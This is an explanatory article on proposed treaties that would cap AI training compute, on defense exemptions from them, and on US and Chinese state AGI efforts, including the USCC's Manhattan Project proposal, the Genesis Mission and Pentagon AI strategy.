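# State-run AGI projects and defense exemptions in treaties that limit AI training

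## What would a treaty on AI training limit, and what is a defense exemption?

A treaty on AI training would be an agreement among states to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have proposed several. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of these proposals and found that most of their measures are variants of the same few ideas. Nearly all depend on controlling the specialized chips developers need for the largest models.

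The proposals stem from worry about the AI that companies are trying to build. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some also aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that states should stop its development, perhaps for decades, until somebody does. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, which published their draft treaty in November 2025 and later revised it. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and is among the most detailed of the proposals.

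A defense exemption is a clause that frees military, intelligence or national-security activity from some or all of the duties in a treaty or law. If a treaty on AI training contained one, a government might be able to train a model above the limit in a military facility without breaking the treaty. No treaty on AI training exists, so this loophole is a prediction based on draft texts, existing laws, older treaties and governments' announced plans.

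### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that determine what the model produces from a given input. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. For a language model, a computer predicts the next word in a piece of text, measures how far off the prediction was, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. A training run is one complete round of this process. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a huge general dataset, then do post-training, which adjusts the model further so that it follows instructions or handles particular tasks well.

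The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word-pieces in the training data.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion word-pieces. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware. The MIRI draft would count either the raw number of operations or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the count by switching to a less precise number format.

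Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities rather than the operations used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. Operations are easier to define and measure, and they track capability loosely but usefully. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores alone, its estimates for models with known figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

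A fixed cap on training compute would also permit steadily stronger models as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP does today. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

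The standard unit for comparing computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second in training. At that speed, one chip would need 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand chips would need about 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would take a thousand H100s 16 years, or 100,000 of them about two months.

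During training, those chips constantly exchange their adjustments to the parameters. This takes far faster connections than running a finished model does, so developers put the chips in one data center or a few. They do this for engineering convenience, and it could change. Epoch AI mentions spreading a run across more clusters as one way to keep scaling. One of the largest sites today, the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If all of it worked on one run at the efficiency above, the run would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than half an hour.

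### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft's central rule is a cap that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are monitored. A state must report each of these runs before it starts and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train without permission below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week.

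A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Without it, a developer could keep improving an old model that was already far above the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and a treaty can forbid large modifications to these models even though it cannot recall the files. People could still use existing models as they are.

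The industry already trains models well above the cap. The table compares the cap with some well-known models. The estimates in the first two rows come from Scher and colleagues, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

| Model (developer) | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
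| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 500 |

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the cap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 if trends continued. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but it does not forbid training them.

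Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they want a margin for better training methods that researchers may discover despite the ban. They describe their figures as best guesses, which the treaty's technical body could change. They also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the size of existing fleets and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

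A government that wanted to build AGI would presumably want frontier training, meaning runs at or near the largest scale yet reached. Those runs would be hundreds of times larger than this cap allows, so neither a loose reading of the cap nor a small exemption for military research would cover them.

### Three duties, and what an exemption would lift

A cap alone relies on each state to keep its word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of technical ways to enforce limits on computing power, points out that existing legal compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Rival states are unlikely to accept self-reporting from each other, so the MIRI draft adds two duties beyond staying under the cap.

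One requirement of the draft treaty is that states declare any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips share a building or a fast network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that threshold. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the training cap, and because few private individuals own that many H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025).

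The other is to admit inspectors. The draft provides for continuous checks at declared clusters. These may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of the work the operator claims to have done. The draft also provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. One party names a place it suspects, and if the treaty's Executive Council agrees, the host must open it within 24 hours.

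A defense exemption can lift one, two or all three of these duties. If it lifts only the duty to admit inspectors, a military cluster is still on the register and subject to the cap, but other states have little beyond the owner's word that no one is training a large model there. If it also lifts the duty to declare, they may not know that the cluster exists. An exemption from the cap alone would let a defense ministry train a model of any size, though it would still have to declare the cluster and admit inspectors. If the exemption lifts all three duties, a state could train a model of any size in secret without violating the treaty.

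A defense exemption differs from ordinary cheating because the training it covers is legal. Under any treaty, a state might exceed the training cap and hide it from the other parties. The MIRI draft treats an unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it allows other states to respond with sanctions, sabotage of the project or, as a last resort, military force. An exemption would remove the legal basis for that response. It would also let a state turn inspectors away from a military data center, so a refusal would no longer suggest a violation.

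The MIRI draft contains no defense exemption. It does let the technical body authorize runs above the cap for civilian or safety purposes, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These runs remain under supervision, and either the United States or China can veto them. Another clause permits more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sites that are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues reasonably explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies run large computers for purposes unrelated to AI and may want no monitoring at all. Governments would probably ask for a full exemption for the same reason in a real negotiation, but the draft still requires someone to verify that these sites are not doing prohibited work.

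Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They think there might be enough for smaller measures that build toward the agreement, and they sketch one hypothetical path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China and some information sharing.

### Why a state AGI project is the hardest case

A state AGI project is a program to build AGI that a government funds and directs, either in its own laboratories or through contractors. A US congressional commission recommended one in 2024.

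A state-run project would strain a treaty more than a company would, because governments do the enforcing. The MIRI draft obliges each state to prevent prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction. If a company hides two thousand chips in a warehouse, its government can demand reports from chip owners, check sales records, question the technicians who install cooling equipment, and send the police. It has a strong reason to do so, since the company's violation puts the government in breach of the treaty. But if the army hides the chips, the government that ought to investigate is the one that ordered the project, and it can classify the records and swear the technicians to secrecy.

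Scher and colleagues name two main threats to the agreement, countries that never join and covert state-backed projects inside member countries. They concede that declarations may give too little assurance if a state deliberately undermines its own search for chips. Their remedies rely mostly on sources outside that state's government, such as foreign intelligence services, whistleblowers who can claim asylum abroad, and the sales records of chipmakers, since even classified programs have probably bought their hardware from these companies.

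The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and it would begin with two members, the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets the two governments most able to run a state AGI project veto inspections of their own suspected sites, which weakens challenge inspections as a remedy. Although the rule doesn't mention defense, it would in effect give both governments a partial exemption.

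## Who has proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and on what grounds?

The best-known proposal for a state AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in November 2024. Congress created this twelve-member body in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Commissioner Mike Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it holds about six hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, then publishes a report with recommendations. The commission can only advise, so it cannot fund an AGI project, place contracts for one or order anyone else to do so.

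### What the Commission recommended

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The first part of this definition is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence.

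One of the two steps the commissioners recommended to Congress was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a power plant and a data center. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or safety requirement.

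The other step was for the secretary of defense to assign a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that let the US government move its orders ahead of other customers'. Suppliers must generally accept rated orders. Orders with a DO rating come before ordinary commercial orders, and orders with a DX rating come before both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of its most urgent programs. In 2007, for example, it gave the rating to mine-resistant vehicles for troops in Iraq.

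MeriTalk, a trade publication, described a DX rating as giving a program top funding and resources, but the rating provides no money and only determines who gets scarce goods first. An AGI project with the rating would get priority for goods such as chips, memory, transformers and cooling equipment, and a cloud company building for its own customers would have to wait. The rules apply only within US jurisdiction, so they would bind Nvidia but not the factories in Taiwan that make most of its advanced chips.

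### What became of the recommendation

Congress is not known to have created or funded the program. In February 2025, commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers and officials, according to Axios, and Congress was mostly busy with the budget. In its defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but the committee's job is to study and plan. The larger steps since then, such as the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force, came from the White House.

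The Commission itself seems to have turned to other priorities. All twelve commissioners approved the 28 recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The top recommendation was to create a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) described the large technology program that the commissioners urged that year as mainly for quantum technology, with AI also mentioned. However, one of the ten leading recommendations is in a classified annex that reportedly concerns advanced technologies including AI, so the public cannot be sure that the commissioners dropped the AGI project in 2025.

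The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's 30 recommendations include independent security checks on Chinese models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Neither recommendation requires the government to build anything, and Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI program. This is a little surprising, because Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair in 2026, had defended the AGI project to Axios the year before and said the idea was originally his.

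### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a much fuller case five months before the Commission's report in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until that spring. Much of the series is prediction. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI work by 2027 or 2028, because he thought that officials, once they understood the technology, would find it absurd to leave it to start-ups.

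Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and that better algorithms were adding about as much again. He thought that if both trends held, AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run a vast number of automated researchers at once. He argued that they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that superintelligence would soon follow.

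Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so even a few months' lead might matter. He also thought that AI companies protected their secrets about as well as ordinary technology firms do, and that Chinese intelligence could steal the algorithms or the finished weights. In his view, only a government could supply the personnel vetting, isolated data centers and counterintelligence needed to prevent this theft.

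He suggested that the government might contract with the companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with the cloud companies and AI developers, while the core researchers moved to a secure site. He did not think it would have to nationalize the companies outright. He argued that a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because the United States could use some of it for extra months of work on controlling the systems. It could later offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

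Parts of Aschenbrenner's case depend on each other less than his presentation suggests. His point about theft is strong, but a government could demand the same vetting and isolated data centers from companies that stay under a training cap. The case for a race also requires that the lead be long enough to leave time for safety work, that the government use that time for it, and that China not interfere in the meantime. A government that had justified an enormous project by the danger of coming second would find it hard to slow down near the end.

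### Public ownership without a race

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants state control for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects that a few very rich owners control it while the public bears the risk. His opening argument does not involve China.

Ackerman's evidence comes from the companies and their employees. He cites a draft bill backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. He treats these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm. That is a harsh reading of a rule about when the government steps in, though he is right that the company helped choose the numbers. He also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills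 everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman writes that people outside the companies cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to inflate share prices.

Public ownership of this kind would be compatible with a treaty. Ackerman's argument does not require a nationalized company to build AGI first, so the company could stay under a cap and admit inspectors. The Commission's project would need an exemption under any cap close to the MIRI draft's, because the project's stated purpose is to win a race in frontier AI. Even with nationalization, the government would have to police its own laboratories, and it might later decide to use the companies it had bought to restrain.

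### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters when the 2024 report came out that "China is racing towards AGI." The case for a crash program depends heavily on this claim. If China was not racing, an American program might prompt it to start.

The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report the same day and found nothing in it that supported Helberg. He wrote in his newsletter, *Obsolete*, that its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. The USCC's summary of its findings is consistent with his complaint, since it identifies no Chinese program to build AGI. The summary describes rapid progress in China, heavy investment and military uses such as autonomous vehicles and data processing. It also describes China's results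 as mixed and says the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and models.

Lovely also examined China's 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry. He judged that target to be ordinary industrial growth, far too modest for a country that expected AGI. He also pointed out mistakes in the Commission's report, including references to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out to be imaginary.

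The criticism has limits. Wrong product names suggest careless drafting but reveal little about what China's leaders want. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence about policy in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed many governments' views. Lovely also warned against taking official statements at face value. His best argument is that the commission had a large staff and a motive to find evidence of a Chinese race, yet published none. But the commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so the lack of evidence in the public report counts for less than it would if they had used only open sources.

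Some public evidence suggests Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence," a phrase often translated as AGI. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said openly that AGI is his goal. But one phrase in a Politburo statement doesn't show that the state is funding an AGI project, and OpenAI had the same goal as DeepSeek for years without anyone taking it for US government policy.

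Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment, and he later joined the State Department as an under secretary. Kuiken and Schriver came closest to replying in their interview with Axios, although neither mentioned Lovely. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Schriver said he would worry more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model a few weeks earlier, which made both remarks more persuasive than they would have been in November.

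Kuiken's argument gives a government reason to prepare for a race that may not be happening. Such preparation can be sensible, but the same reasoning could justify the program whatever China did, because missing evidence would never count against it. It also supports cheaper precautions, such as better intelligence on Chinese data centers. When the interviewer asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks along the way, but his preference does not help if neither government can control the system.

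US government bodies have since described a Chinese strategy that looks less like a race to AGI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, keeps the Commission's 2024 definition of AGI but concentrates on openly released models and data from Chinese factories. It warns that these could give China lasting advantages even if controls on training compute succeed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, found that China spreads open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to make other countries dependent on them. The report also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

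None of this rules out a secret program, and a country can pursue both wide adoption and AGI. But a state that mainly wants its models used throughout industry has less need for an enormous training run than a state trying to reach superintelligence first. A state focused on adoption might also accept a training cap more readily, at least if it could keep using existing models.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

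Several writers argue that an American crash program would leave the United States less safe even if China is racing to build AGI or soon will be.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made one version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival has a reason to stop a project to build superintelligence before it finishes, because the project's owner could dominate every other state if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the owner lost control of the system.

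The rival would also have the means to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe options that escalate from spying to cyberattacks that covertly spoil training runs, and then to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply. They expect the major powers to settle into a standoff in which each holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Some advocates imagine the new Manhattan Project as a giant secure complex in the desert, which would make the bid obvious to everyone.

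This deterrent is less dependable than the nuclear one it is modeled on. Other states can see a missile launch, but nobody knows when a training run becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. A physical strike on a data center in the United States or China could itself start a war, so each side may doubt that the other would dare. Rivals would also have to find the project, a problem discussed in a later section. Still, their incentive to sabotage it is hard to dispute. A defense exemption would make the project lawful but no less threatening to rivals, so that incentive would remain.

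Advocates of a race to build superintelligence assume that the technology would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that understands the stakes may go to war to avoid losing. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. If they do keep control, a few officials would hold power that no court or legislature could check, which would undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend.

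They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, whereas advocates of racing usually picture a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easiest to see with four payoffs for one country: R if both countries hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

p × (R − T) > (1 − p) × (P − S).

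In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back (T) is larger than the payoff when both hold back (R), and racing is better whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, R is larger than T because winning a dangerous race is worse than having no race. Each side then does better by holding back if the probability that the other will also hold back (p) is high enough. With illustrative payoffs of R = 10, T = 6, P = 2 when both race, and S = 0 for holding back while the other races, p must be above one third.

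The result depends heavily on S. If superintelligence is decisive, being the only country to hold back would be a disaster. Changing S from 0 to −20 in the same example raises the threshold from 33% to about 85%. So the assumption that makes racing dangerous also means that each government would need to be very sure the other would stop before it stopped itself. Inspections could supply some of that confidence, and a defense exemption would take much of it away. Inspections, however good, will not persuade someone who thinks that winning is better than mutual restraint. Kuiken's remarks suggest that he may hold that view, but he did not discuss a treaty.

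In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, considered whether the United States should merge its AI projects. A merger would end competition among American companies, which might let them work more carefully, but it might also alarm China into moving faster. Davidson and Hadshar were also unsure how it would affect security, since a single project could be better protected but would be a more attractive target. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because a single state-backed project would have no competitors to check it or to give customers and employees somewhere else to go. They tentatively concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

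A single project would give treaty inspectors fewer places to watch, which is a real advantage unless a defense exemption keeps them out.

### What the first Manhattan Project was like

Advocates chose the name to convey urgency. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and supporters and critics have argued over the comparison since.

The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 and cost about $2 billion at the time. In its peak year it took about 0.4% of US economic output, which Aschenbrenner translated into roughly $100 billion a year today. He called that surprisingly small, because he expected AI investment to reach a trillion dollars a year. Spending alone would therefore not distinguish a state AGI project from the corporate projects he expected anyway.

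The Manhattan Project differed from the Commission's proposal in ownership. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were contracts with industry, and companies such as DuPont did indeed do much of the construction. But the Army directed the work, and the government owned the main plants and the bombs. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* says that Washington started the project, oversaw all of it and afterwards controlled nuclear technology at home. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), adds that the leading figures in AI are business owners with large conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials made the bomb. The Commission's version would pay companies that already own the models, the chips and most of the expertise, and the recommendation does not say who would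 own the result.

The government also kept the bomb secret from most of the people building it, from the public and from nearly all of Congress. The secrecy was more effective against people who might have overseen the project than against the main rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one. Aschenbrenner proposes much stricter security for AGI partly because of this history, but it would also shut out domestic critics and treaty inspectors.

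The race with Germany is perhaps the most awkward part of the comparison. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A writer in Common Dreams, arguing against an AI version, notes that the German threat had largely faded by the time the project was under way. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman to restrict the bomb's use, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan. A defense exemption that governments justified by fear of a Chinese AGI project could outlast that fear in the same way, because by then there would be an organization, a budget and an almost finished model.

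In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a scholar of nuclear politics, thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is useful in one respect and misleading in others. She thinks it rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a powerful model. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons sees similar worry about the heads of AI companies.

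Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be released to the public for general use and improvement. A nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, through people who might use it for a cyberattack or to help develop a biological weapon. A state AGI project might avoid the risks of public release by keeping its model secret, but the decision about how to use it could then rest with the president, who already has sole authority over the nuclear arsenal.

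## What have governments set up since 2024?

The US government has started several large AI programs since the Commission recommended an AGI project in 2024, and President Trump compared one of them to the Manhattan Project when he launched it. None of these programs has the stated purpose of building AGI. But some have classified parts, and some give the government computers or powers that an AGI project would need. China's government also spends heavily on AI and supports at least one institute that studies AGI.

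Four criteria help show how close such a program is to a state AGI project: state money, state direction, frontier training and secrecy. State direction means officials decide what to build and when. A ministry that buys a finished model from a company does not direct the model's training, however much it pays. A government could run an AGI project openly, but secrecy matters because it affects whether rivals would learn of the project.

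By October 2026 the Trump administration was using "Super Intelligence," or SI, as its name for AI in general, so a program with that name may not be an effort to build superintelligence. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House promises to win a race for Super Intelligence and lists a competition for schoolchildren among the initiatives.

### The Genesis Mission

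Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, says the United States is in a race for dominance in AI and calls for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It does not mention AGI, and the job it gives the Department of Energy is narrower than this language suggests. The department must build a shared computing platform where scientists can use federal research data, train models for particular fields, and run AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) to test hypotheses and automate research. The order also calls for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges in areas such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

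The order names no sum, and an executive order cannot appropriate money. The department later made $293 million available for research, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, involving more than 15 agencies, including the Pentagon (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Agencies will contribute data and research facilities as well as grants, so it is hard to tell how much of the $5 billion is new money. Even if all of it were new and spent in one year, it would be about a twentieth of the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner reached by scaling up the original Manhattan Project.

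The order does allow large training runs. The platform must include computers capable of "large-scale model training" and foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for the scientific fields it covers. The department also plans to have enough hardware for frontier training. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that it would build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about two months to repeat the Grok 4 run. Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so Solstice could repeat it in less time if the department used the whole machine.

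So far the department has mostly chosen very different projects. It selected 278 projects in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168, the department's own laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. Selection only began negotiations over the awards, and the department kept the right to withdraw.

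In October the department chose 12 projects for a second phase, worth $159 million, or about $13 million each on average, and put the first-year portfolio at 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the winners, including a company that will simulate its fusion device and a university team that will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on it. By comparison, repeating the Grok 4 training run would take roughly 140 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $280 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. The researchers can also use the department's computers, so the awards understate their resources, but the descriptions of these projects don't mention any work that would need a run of that size.

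The Genesis Mission relies on companies for frontier models. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. As of July 2026, the department's overview, *The Genesis Mission* (2025, since updated), reported more than $800 million in commitments from partners. These partners supply models and software to research teams. Such arrangements are what one would expect from a program to apply AI to science, though a government training its own frontier model might also want them in the meantime.

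The government funds and directs the Genesis Mission, but there is no good public evidence that the mission does frontier training. In August 2026 the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative as part of the mission and invited applications. The name suggests that the government will support models anyone can download, and the size of those models will matter more than the number of projects in the portfolio.

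A scientific model could also exceed a treaty's cap while being far from the frontier. The company EvolutionaryScale reported in 2024 that it had used about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model, which is almost exactly the cap in the MIRI draft. A larger successor would therefore need special authorization under that draft, even if its developers had no interest in AGI.

### Science and weapons in one department

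The Energy Department also runs the main US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, through its National Nuclear Security Administration. Trump included national-security sites among the resources the Genesis Mission would bring together, and he required the platform to meet the government's classification standards. Weapons laboratories have also joined the science projects. Los Alamos leads seven of them, including one that would use AI to help qualify new nuclear fuels, MeriTalk reported.

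There are good scientific reasons for this overlap. Weapons laboratories have run some of the world's fastest computers for decades because the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and has relied on simulation since. But the overlap would make it harder for a treaty to separate civilian from military computing. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists at all three weapons laboratories would share for national-security research.

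Venado has 2,560 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, so it could reach the MIRI draft's cap in about four and a half days. It would need about six years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A government could easily break a strict treaty with such a computer, but could not use it to train a frontier model in any useful time.

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It strengthened the link between Genesis and defense by instructing the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national-security missions. Military users had already planned to use the science platform under the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy.

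### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed that strategy on January 9, 2026. The "Department of War" in its title is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects to lead that change (Department of War, 2026). One tests new ways to fight with AI in elite units, and another develops AI agents for planning campaigns and choosing targets. A third, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.

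Almost everything in the public text is about using AI. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he told the Department of War to make this a main criterion when it buys models. He also prefers competition among small teams to central planning, which is nearly the opposite of how the Army ran the Manhattan Project. The department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* likewise promises to extend the American lead in military AI "deployment."

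The memorandum promises "substantial resources" for more computing power, from data centers to equipment in the field, but gives no figure. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He may have meant "alignment" as AI researchers use it, which is making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, or he may have meant agreement among the department's many offices, since the passage is about bureaucratic speed. Either way, he was willing to accept mistakes in order to move quickly.

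In the strategy memorandum, Hegseth ordered faster work on special initiatives described only in a separate classified annex. The annex is weak evidence of a frontier training run, because armed forces classify many things, including the weaknesses of enemy weapons and the sources of their own data. But a foreign government could not tell from the public memorandum whether the Pentagon was training a large model.

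The June directive has the same problem. Trump called for a classified annex and a plan to give military and intelligence agencies enough computing power, both within 90 days. The plan should include new high-security AI data centers, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as places "to run" future AI systems. That explanation makes sense, because running a model for thousands of analysts takes many chips. But if the builders connect those chips with fast enough links, the government could also use the site for training.

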